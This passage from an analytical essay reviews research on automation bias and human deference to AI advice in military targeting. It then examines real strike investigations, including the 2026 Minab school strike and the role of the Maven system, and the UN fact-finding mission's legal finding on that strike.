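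After the first answer, in eight of the nine conditions, the cadet saw a message that a team member had identified the aircraft as friendly or enemy. The message described the team member as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as extensively tested for these conditions or still in testing. The cadet could then keep the first answer or change it. Kahn and colleagues assigned the conditions at random, including whether the advice was right, so an "extensively tested" algorithm was wrong as often as one still in testing.

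Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with members of the public who had done the same task in 2022, in an experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries that Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024. They used only the 702 participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university, to make the comparison fairer.

| Easy trials with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 516 | 1,592 |
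| Changed the answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted estimate for following wrong advice (95% confidence interval) | 8.3% (4.4 to 12.1) | 18.2% (15.0 to 21.3) |

Both pairs of figures on wrong advice show the cadets making the error less than half as often as the public. The two pairs differ because they use different denominators. The 516 trials appear to be all the cadets' easy trials with AI advice, right or wrong. There should be about 524 of these, because 236 cadets did five easy trials each and four of the nine conditions involved an AI. The advice was right in about half of them, which made the error impossible. The adjusted estimates come from a regression on 870 trials, cadets and public together, in which the AI's advice was wrong. Leaving out the trials with right advice roughly halves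 the denominator and so roughly doubles the rate. The regression also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and knowledge of AI.

Even the higher figures understate how often people changed their answers when the program contradicted them, because some respondents had already made the same mistake as the program and had no right answer to abandon. In the practice round, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent. If their first answers in the easy trials were about as accurate, the cadets abandoned roughly 11 per cent of their right answers after wrong AI advice, and the public roughly 35 per cent. This estimate is rough because the practice round was untimed.

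The figures on rejecting correct advice are much less informative. If the advice was right in about half of the cadets' 516 trials, the 229 "rejections" make up almost nine-tenths of the roughly 258 trials with correct advice. Cadets who usually identified the aircraft correctly by themselves are unlikely to have rejected correct advice that often. The count seems to include everyone who did not change their answer, even those whose first answer already agreed with the advice. A cadet who answered "enemy", saw that the algorithm agreed and kept that answer would then count as averse to algorithms.

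Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer. They still conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them readier to accept good advice. The similar percentages are weak evidence for this conclusion, though it may be true. A better measure would include only people who first answered wrongly and then received correct advice, but the published totals do not separate them out. Whether people accept good advice matters for civilians because such advice can prevent a strike as well as start one. Kahn and colleagues count the *Vincennes* as a case of aversion because the crew acted against their own system.

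### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more careful, though they say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and the cadets knew more about it than the public did. About 14 per cent answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly, compared with about 0.3 per cent of the original sample (25 of 9,000 people).

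The regression does not support knowledge of AI as the explanation for the difference between cadets and the public. That difference remained after the adjustment, and neither respondents' AI background nor their trust in AI predicted whether they followed wrong advice. This is surprising because the effect of AI background was one of the main findings of the 2024 study. Horowitz and Kahn found a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little more relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The 2026 comparison may be too small to detect such a pattern, since the cadets made only 20 errors.

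Skill at the task is another possible explanation. There were only two answers to choose from, so a practice score of 52 per cent is barely better than guessing. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart loses little by following an adviser. In the regression, the practice score did not predict errors either, but a score based on five aircraft is a crude measure of skill. The cadets may also have tried harder, because they were answering for their own academy and received a small amount of course credit, while the public were answering a general survey.

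The cadets did respond to one part of the message, the description of the adviser's testing. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. For the public the two rates were almost equal. (The summary tables give overall rates about twice as high, so the difference between the rates is more informative than their levels.) Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested system more is sensible if the testing was real and showed good results. In the experiment the label was unrelated to accuracy, and the cadets could not find that out. An officer whose only information about a program is the developer's assurance that it has been tested is in much the same position.

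Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human made little difference. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of trials when advised by an AI and 6.1 per cent when advised by a human analyst. For the public, the rates were 12.1 and 11.1 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant, so much of the switching attributed to automation bias may be ordinary deference to a colleague. In the full 2024 sample, which included older people and people without a university education, the differences between conditions were significant, and participants were especially likely to switch when the adviser was described as well tested.

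The experiment differs from the decision about the municipal building in several ways. It involved only friendly and enemy aircraft, so it did not test whether people become more careful when a mistake would kill civilians. It also could not detect errors of omission, because respondents who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. These errors may be the more dangerous kind in targeting, because if the program does not mark a clinic across the road, nobody may think to look for it. The participants were student cadets, and 236 of the 529 whom the course director invited took part. None of them worked on a targeting staff or had another sixty aircraft waiting to be identified.

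The two samples were also taken three years apart, during which chatbots came into wide use. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. The first point is fair, but the second is less certain for people under 26, who have taken up chatbots faster than most.

### Random advice about whom to kill

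*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) included civilians among the possible targets and found far more deference. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images in succession, each for 650 milliseconds. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own answer, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded participants that a mistake could mean the suffering and death of children.

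The robot told participants at the start that it could make mistakes, but its advice was random. It disagreed with the participant in half of the 12 trials. Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right.

| | Experiment 1: 135 people in a laboratory | Experiment 2: 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision on firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
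| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy of final answers when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When a robot with no relevant information disagreed with participants, their accuracy fell by 18 percentage points in the first experiment and by 24, to below chance, in the second. The robot's appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, some participants interacted with a life-sized humanoid and others with a projection of it, and the results did not differ. In the second, participants changed their minds in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talkative humanoid and 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its advice in a text box. People are therefore likely to defer to software on an ordinary screen nearly as much as to a humanoid robot.

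Participants kept some judgement of their own, as they were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. The regression estimates also imply that the odds of a reversal were about 1.6 times as high when the first answer was "enemy" as when it was "civilian". This difference favours restraint, but it was far too small to offset the robot's influence.

The participants were not clearly foolish to follow the robot. They were unsure of their first answers, with an average confidence of about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second experiment they also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, which gave them good reason to follow it when in doubt. Their mistake was to believe the robot was competent without any evidence. Holbrook and colleagues had no human adviser for comparison, so their results do not show that people would have resisted a stranger's random guesses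 any better.

Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real target identification and that the participants, drawn first from a university and then from the general public, had no military expertise. The main difference from the aircraft experiment is probably the evidence participants had when deciding. The cadets had a picture and a guide, so they could check the algorithm's answer against details such as the shape of a wing. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of what they had seen. An officer with recent images and an independent source is closer to the cadets' position, while one who sees only a dot, a label and a score has even less evidence than Holbrook's participants did.

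Both experiments also asked people to answer before they saw the advice. A reviewer of nominated targets sees the program's answer first, because it is the reason he is looking at the building. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a while before they receive a recommendation, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and others in which such measures reduced overtrust, although the task was to plan healthy meals. If the measures also work in targeting, the two experiments included a safeguard that many reviewers lack, and may understate how readily those reviewers agree with the program.

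### Israeli personnel and a replica of a real system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports two experiments in a more realistic setting, with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The experiments used a replica of the interface and functions of a decision-support system used in military targeting. According to the abstract, which the security technologist Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, they found strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. Adding features that explained the recommendations reduced this aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

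This is the best evidence that military reviewers do not simply approve what a program proposes. The sample is almost nine times the size of the West Point sample, the participants belonged to an armed force that uses such systems, and the scenarios included harm to civilians. The extra caution at high collateral damage also fits the purpose of the law, since a wrong identification kills the most people in those cases.

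However, calling this "aversion" implies that rejecting the advice is a mistake. That is true of correct advice about whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. But a recommendation to strike a building with many people inside may have no agreed right answer, and an officer who rejects it may be applying the rule on proportionality. For the same reason, explanations that reduce aversion may not protect civilians. They do if they help an officer tell good recommendations from bad ones, but if they only make him more comfortable with recommendations in general, he will approve more strikes of both kinds. Citing a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

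The experiments also took place outside an actual campaign. A participant who knows that researchers are studying his decisions has reason to take care over each one, and he has no superior asking why the list is late. The experiments show that military personnel can be sceptical of a targeting program when they have the chance, but not how long that scepticism lasts through a night of repetitive approvals.

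Scepticism about individual recommendations also does not limit the number of strikes. Decision-support systems let armed forces generate and attack a larger number of lawful targets more quickly, which an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) treats as a separate effect.

### Why reliable systems can get less scrutiny

People will probably make fewer mistakes overall with a better program, but they may also become worse at catching the mistakes that remain. In a 2016 review of research on automation bias, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera concluded that people made significantly more errors of this kind when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

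This happens because people learn from checking whether it is worth the effort. An officer who examines 100 proposals and finds 20 wrong learns that it is. If he finds only one wrong, nearly every check is wasted work, and he has other things to do. After a few weeks with so few errors, he may look at little besides the score. This isn't simply laziness, because the program has been right almost every time.

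This can cancel out an improvement in the software. Suppose a program gets 20 of every 100 proposals wrong and an alert officer catches 16 of them, so 4 get through. A new version gets only 5 wrong, but the officer now seldom sees a mistake and catches just 1, so 4 still get through.

The research is not a reason for armed forces to prefer less accurate software, since with no human check the new version would pass 5 wrong proposals in 100 and the old one 20. But it does mean that nobody can calculate the safety of the whole process by measuring the program and the reviewer separately and combining the two figures. Reviewers catch a larger share of errors when errors are more frequent, so a test with many planted mistakes will overstate how vigilant they are in ordinary work. Planting a few mistakes during real work might help keep them alert.

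Language models may make checking even harder, because their output reads well whether or not it is correct. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which users spent less and less time checking the answers, and relied on the model even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". The article also cites a Princeton paper on a popular chatbot whose default manner made people more confident but "no closer to the truth". Neither finding concerns targeting staffs, but a lawyer reading a legal case that a language model has drafted may also be tempted to check it less carefully.

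### Orders, rank and the feeling of having acted

Approving a strike on a machine's advice may also change how much a person feels that the act is his own. Psychologists call the feeling of causing something by one's own action the sense of agency, and often measure it indirectly. One measure uses intentional binding, the tendency to perceive the delay between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it was. In an experiment, a participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the interval. A longer estimate indicates a weaker sense of agency. An advantage of this measure is that participants cannot easily adjust their answers to look responsible.

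In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) studied coercion. Volunteers took turns as a commander, an agent and a victim, and the commander could order the agent to give the victim painful electric shocks. Agents had a weaker sense of agency under orders than when they chose freely. Commanders' sense of agency also fell when they acted through someone else. Between them, the two people seem to have felt less agency over the shock than one person acting alone.

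If targeting works similarly, dividing a decision among an analyst, an approving officer and a pilot could weaken each person's sense of having caused the deaths. Combatants' answers to Red Cross questionnaires also suggested this. But the experiment used volunteers and electric shocks, and its orders are only loosely comparable to a program's proposal, which the officer may refuse. The proposal is more like an order if his superiors have told him how many targets to approve by morning.

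In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (2020), Caspar and another group of colleagues compared military personnel of different rank and training in a similar task. People working in a strict hierarchy had a weaker sense of agency even when they chose freely, but trained officers had a stronger one. This is mildly reassuring about the people who approve strikes, who are normally officers, but less so about the junior staff who prepare the folders. Because the study compared existing groups, it cannot show that the training caused the difference. People with a strong sense of responsibility may be more likely to become officers.

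*Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a brain-imaging study, found that officer cadets had a weaker sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even when they did so to spare someone else. The researchers suggest that disobeying is a more complex decision for cadets, and that they do not fully see it as their own. The analyst who wants to object to the strike on the municipal building may therefore find it hard to see the objection as hers, apart from any fear for her career.

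Caspar and her colleagues have since added AI to the task. Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino (2026), in *Exploring human-autonomous interactions*, list a shift of responsibility among the dangers of working with autonomous systems and cite experiments they ran with her. In one, reported in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets played drone operators deciding whether to attack when enemies were present and civilians might be at risk. They worked without support, with an aggressive AI or with a conservative one. In the morally difficult cases, the AI's recommendations influenced their decisions, and they said they felt less responsible when either AI was involved. However, the indirect measure showed a stronger sense of agency in the difficult cases.

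The two measures therefore give conflicting results and do not show that AI simply removes a soldier's sense of having acted. What the cadets said about their responsibility may matter more for accountability, since a person who feels less responsible has less reason to check. The conservative AI also influenced the cadets. If advice can make them hold back as well as attack, an armed force affects the risk to civilians when it chooses how cautious its software will be. None of these measures bears on legal responsibility, which does not depend on how an officer perceives the delay after pressing a key.

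### What officers, cadets and the public say

In 2024, Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and scholar, and Robert Sparrow, who had raised the problem of the responsibility gap, published a survey of American military cadets' views on military AI. In 2025, Lushenko published a conjoint experiment in the US military. In a conjoint experiment, respondents judge invented systems whose features, such as their purpose or the degree of human oversight, vary at random. By comparing the ratings, the researcher can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers trust, even if respondents could not explain their reasons.

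According to Kahn and colleagues, the two studies show that military respondents trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". The cadets in their own survey fit this description. The balances below are the percentage who agreed with each statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

| Statement | Cadets | Public aged 25 or under |
|---|---|---|
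| AI has many beneficial applications | +87.7 | +72.5 |
| AI is exciting | +79.5 | +61.6 |
| AI is dangerous | +36.2 | +16.2 |
| AI is sinister | −32.8 | +6.9 |
| AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans | −6.9 | +26.6 |

The cadets were both more enthusiastic and more worried about AI. Of their answers, their doubt about its accuracy matters most for targeting, because a reviewer who thinks a machine is more accurate than he is has little reason to overrule it.

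The public is more accepting of military AI than the campaign against "killer robots" might suggest. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate).

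| Use of AI | Germany | France | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.33 | 5.39 | 5.08 |
| Recommend safe evacuation routes | 5.10 | 5.08 | 4.94 |
| Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.91 | 5.06 | 4.71 |
| Identify potential targets for future air strikes | 4.92 | 5.03 | 4.67 |
| Suggest attack options during combat | 4.80 | 4.93 | 4.45 |
| Destroy enemy units without human intervention | 4.15 | 4.42 | 3.89 |

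In all nine countries, people were least willing to accept the fully autonomous weapon, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom. In Germany, France and the United Kingdom, respondents found identifying targets for air strikes about as acceptable as jamming enemy radios with drones. Between 20% and 30% of respondents in these three countries gave no rating for target identification, so many had no settled view.

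People who expected AI to benefit society were much more likely to approve of its military uses. Each additional point on the seven-point scale of expected benefits was associated with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for each point on a scale of willingness to use military force. Moral opposition to autonomous killing was almost unrelated to overall support for the six uses, though it did predict opposition to the autonomous weapon. Unexpectedly, people who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may fear falling behind an adversary, or may see AI as powerful in both good and bad ways. A survey taken at a single time cannot show which explanation is right. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of such weapons, and it ended on 2 March 2026, too early to capture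 much reaction to reports of AI in the war with Iran.

Stated attitudes are good evidence of the rules people endorse. A government that wanted to field a fully autonomous weapon could learn from this survey where to expect resistance. An armed force can survey its officers to find out whether they understand its policy on human oversight, or whether they would distrust a new program too much to switch it on.

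Survey answers about trust in AI are poor evidence of what the same people would do with a recommendation on the screen. The West Point study measured both trust and behaviour, and general trust in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. Surveys of soldiers' conduct towards civilians have a similar weakness. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military decisions, some participants received moral advice from a robot. One of them wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and nobody in that group mentioned following the advice blindly. Holbrook's participants did a different task, so their results do not contradict this, but most of the time they gave way to a robot whose advice was random, and people who defer to a machine may not notice that they are doing so.

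Survey questions also leave out the circumstances that matter most in targeting. Respondents in Germany, France and Britain rated their agreement that machines should never decide over life and death without human control at more than 6 out of 7 on average. But they mostly accepted AI that identifies targets for air strikes, presumably because they assumed that a person would check the targets. The question did not specify how long that person would have or what evidence he would see, so the answers do not show whether the public would accept an approval that took fifteen seconds.

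## Investigations of single strikes

Investigators who study a real strike can learn things that survey questions leave out, such as how much time the reviewers had and what they assumed somebody else had checked. Sometimes they can also compare the crew's memories with the machine's recordings. But governments mostly investigate strikes with serious failures that became public, so these cases cannot be used to estimate how often software makes or prevents mistakes. Investigators also know how the strike ended, which can make a missed clue look more obvious than it was at the time.

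### Errors by crews, analysts and software

In the US Navy's 1988 investigation of the *Vincennes*, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, data tapes from the cruiser's Aegis combat system showed Iran Air Flight 655 climbing steadily from take-off until the missiles struck, inside a commercial air route and transmitting a civilian identification code. The crew believed they were facing an Iranian F-14 fighter. One operator had reported a military code, which his equipment had probably picked up from another aircraft at the departure airport because it was still set to listen there. Fogarty concluded that another crew member had then unconsciously fitted later readings to the expectation of an F-14, an error he called "scenario fulfillment". The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and it shot down the airliner only about seven minutes after take-off. Aegis gave the altitude as a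 number, so the crew had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot crews made the opposite mistake and believed a wrong classification. On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a returning British Tornado, killing both airmen, after the system classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. On 2 April another Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, which the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile. A British board of inquiry found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. They had trained to recognise generic threats, not false alarms, and the communications equipment that would have shown them more of the air traffic was still on its way from the United States. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed.

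The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reported that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, so even a very rare error was likely to bring one down.

More trust in the software could have saved the airliner, but less could have saved the Tornado, so a general instruction to rely on software, or to doubt it, would have helped one of the crews that fired and harmed the other. Both crews needed a quick way to check what they believed, such as a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing, or a working link to other units.

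Human error was the decisive cause of the mistaken US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. American forces were expecting an attack on the airport, where a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and many more Afghans three days earlier. Analysts followed a white Toyota by drone for about eight hours and concluded that the containers its driver was loading held explosives, but they probably held water. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed him and nine members of his family, including seven children.

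The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of the law. Video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, but he thought the child was easy to miss in real time. The analysts had eight hours, far longer than a fifteen-second approval, but the extra time did not help because they treated each new observation as further evidence for what they already suspected.

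At Barisha in Syria in 2019, by contrast, the Maven software reportedly found the vehicle that American forces then attacked. Most of their surveillance was trained on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound, about 300 metres away, Shabibi writes, and human observers had missed the vehicle, in which farm labourers were driving home. Without Maven's detection, the ground commander might never have called in the attack. But somebody still had to judge the vehicle a threat, and the published accounts do not give the evidence for that judgement. Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book. The Pentagon had opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Barisha is the clearest example of software starting a chain of events that led to civilian deaths, but the evidence for Maven's part comes from one journalist's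 reporting.

### How a school in Minab stayed on the target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and grounds of the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran. According to the Los Angeles Times, no American targeting error this century has killed more children.

The school building was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Amnesty International examined more than 30 satellite images, some over a decade old, together with 28 videos and 30 photographs. According to Military Times, Amnesty's analysts found that a wall between the school and the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. Commercial satellite images suggest that the walls and separate entrances were finished by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football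 pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had a website and was active on social media, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

The naval installation was less than 100 yards away and may have been a lawful target. At least eight structures across the compound took direct hits, according to a satellite analysis by Human Rights Watch (2026). The organisation added that if the compound was in military use, Iranian authorities appeared to have broken the law themselves by putting civilians at unnecessary risk. Even then, the United States would still have had a duty to check what each building was.

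In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the database the armed forces use to develop targets, so the notes never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times article from June, describes the database as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years late, and the US Government Accountability Office had already criticised long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

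The imagery was also seven years old, according to a New York Times report that The Decoder cites. Its age does not fully explain the mistake, because if the pictures dated from about 2019, they should already have shown the wall, the entrances and the pitch, which were visible in 2018. Newer pictures might have made the school more obvious, but somebody still had to compare them with the database description, as the analyst did in 2019 when he or she reached the right conclusion.

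### The last days before the strike

Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault in the final days of February. The order left staffs less time to finalise targets, and American forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. The Revolutionary Guard's naval division was a high priority because planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day.

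In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. Before this war, they used Maven to cut much of that work to several minutes. The work included assessing how each target served the operation's objectives, which is separate from checking whether the intelligence is still accurate. The faster process may not have removed a check on the building, but it left fewer hours in which somebody might have looked at the entry again.

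It is unclear whether Centcom, the US command for the Middle East, formally vetted the site. US doctrine allows a commander to skip vetting, although a former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to do so before the first day of a new campaign. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, other officials told CNN that senior commanders had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was out of date, and that this led directly to the strike on the school. The account does not establish whether any of the warnings named the site in Minab.

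Some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information by itself, and the officials could not explain why. If those personnel took the absence of a warning to mean that the data were sound, they made an error of omission, which is a type the West Point experiment could not detect.

The civilian harm team, by then down to one person at Centcom, did not review the site. The officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. A specialist mapping the surroundings of the naval compound could have found the school through its website, its business listing or its painted walls, all of which were public.

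People at the school might still have escaped after the first American and Israeli strikes on Iran, which, according to a timeline by Amnesty International (2026), began at 9.45 am local time. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. A resident of Minab, citing four people with direct knowledge, said that school staff began calling parents at around 10, asking them to collect their children. The provincial governor said the missiles hit at 10.45. A Tomahawk flies to coordinates that planners have given it, so no pilot was over the school to see children in the yard and call off the attack.

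### How many people died

The published death tolls range from just over 150 to at least 175.

| Source | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch, 12 March | at least 175 | no separate figure |
| Iranian state media | 168 | most of the dead |
| General prosecutor in Minab, early April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Los Angeles Times, September | more than 150 | at least 123 |

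The highest figure comes from a Human Rights Watch statement issued less than two weeks after the strike. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives the Iranian state media's figure and notes that there has been no final casualty count.

*Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reproduces the most detailed breakdown of the deaths, which the prosecutor gave. He listed 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 female teachers, the unborn child of one of the teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Some of the parents may have died because they came when the school called.

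UN investigators attributed at least 178 civilian deaths to two American strikes that day. They counted 22 of these deaths at a sports complex in the city of Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab, the same as the prosecutor's count. They probably relied on his figure, in which case the match does not independently confirm it. Human Rights Watch checked part of the record in March by matching some of the names on lists of the dead with details on body bags and caskets. The remaining uncertainty makes little difference to the questions about targeting, because most of the dead were children according to every source.

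### People or software

In March 2026, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to the Pentagon to ask whether staff had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. Six days later, the news site Semafor published *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), which drew on former officers and people familiar with the campaign. It reported that the compound had probably been on a list that the United States compiled over decades, and that analysts had failed to recognise changes in satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or never added it to the database. Albergotti argued that software would have been less likely to make this mistake because it can take in far more images and documents than people can.

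Much of this account describes normal practice rather than what people did in this case. Albergotti's sources said reviewers would have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If anything had seemed odd, they would have flagged it for a computer-vision program to compare old and new images, but the sources did not know whether anyone had requested this comparison. The sources may well be right that software could have caught the mistake, but that would not show whether the staff checked less carefully because they had software.

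The officials who described the Pentagon's investigation in September said some staff did rely too much on Maven. They were involved in the inquiry, so they probably knew more than Albergotti's sources, but they also spoke anonymously and said they could share only some of what they knew. Their account is less well confirmed than the number of articles suggests, because the Hindustan Times and other outlets took the finding about AI from Bloomberg, and the Los Angeles Times article appears to draw on the same Bloomberg investigation. For now, the claim of over-reliance should be treated as coming from a single, well-placed source.

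The March and September accounts can both be true. The false entry got into the database because people did not correct it, and it may have stayed on the target list because other people thought the software would catch it. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that the language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The officials said the site already had its Revolutionary Guard classification when staff entered it into Maven. So even if those reports are right, the software apparently did not nominate the building, though it may have helped put the school on the first day's list.

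According to the Los Angeles Times, a Palantir spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for the data in the system or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but said that military users often come to understand such tools differently from the contract.

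This defence is probably sound for the software itself, since a program that was never meant to detect stale data does not malfunction when it fails to do so. The defence explains less well why staff expected the program to detect it, particularly since former senior officers with high-level clearances now work for Palantir inside Centcom's headquarters. Their job is to keep the software running, which does not necessarily make them responsible for explaining its limits. But somebody should have had that responsibility, because users who wrongly believe that the software checks for stale data are likely to skip their own checks.

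After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said it has already caught some anomalies. If so, the check that staff wrongly assumed they had was technically possible, and having it earlier might have saved the children in Minab. The person did not say how many errors the function misses. Unless Centcom's staff know this, they may come to trust it as they trusted the old software.

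### The UN mission's legal finding

In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. The UN Human Rights Council appointed the mission's independent experts. In the same report, they accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity during its crackdown on protests (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026).

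The experts concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and therefore rejected the possibility that a missile aimed at the naval compound had gone astray. They found no evidence of military use of the school and considered it clearly identifiable as a civilian object.

According to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, an attack is a war crime if the attacker wilfully directs it against civilians or civilian objects as such, or launches it indiscriminately. Nobody has shown that the planners knew they were aiming at a school. But an attack can be indiscriminate because the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, so even a missile strike that hits its coordinates exactly may be indiscriminate if nobody has verified what is there.

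According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and concluded that the United States had acted wilfully, in the sense of recklessly. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes the mission's reasoning that the United States had struck "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

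The public evidence is weakest on whether anyone was aware of the risk. If everyone involved sincerely assumed that a colleague or a program had checked the building, the staff were careless, perhaps grossly so, but it is hard to say who was aware of the risk. If commanders were warned that their intelligence was out of date and ignored the warnings to save time, as officials told CNN, recklessness is a much better description. Which description fits depends on what was in the warnings and who read them. The people who interviewed the service members involved should know both.

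According to The Straits Times, the mission also wrote that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon officials' account that the site became a target because of an old classification. Both could be true if someone linked a recent report about the commander to the old entry. If analysts had recent intelligence about who was there, their failure to notice a working school would be more serious.

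Whatever the planners believed, they had a legal duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. A commander may rely on information from others but remains responsible for assessing its reliability, according to a post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog. The post cites a report to the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, which held that commanders must set up an effective intelligence system and make sure their forces use the available technical means to identify targets. Looking at a recent satellite image was clearly feasible for the United States. Using software to compare it with an older one probably was too, so the law may have required more use of software at this step.

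Just Security, a US-based forum on law and security, applies the presumption of civilian status and considers a working elementary school a clear case. It also explains how the false classification could undermine the rest of the legal review. An officer who believed the building was an unoccupied military facility could expect few civilian deaths and judge the attack proportionate, even with a more careful forecast of the blast.

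The mission based its finding on "reasonable grounds to believe", a lower standard than a criminal court would require for a conviction. Judges at the International Criminal Court have also generally not accepted recklessness as enough to convict, and neither the United States nor Iran has joined that court. The mission's report is not legally binding, but it may be used as evidence in later proceedings.

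The US government rejected the mission's findings without responding to its account of the strike. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said the Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights and that only the Iranian government had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and noted that the United States had left the council. The Pentagon declined to comment. Centcom separately denies carrying out the Lamerd strike, for which the mission also held the United States responsible.

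### The unpublished Pentagon report

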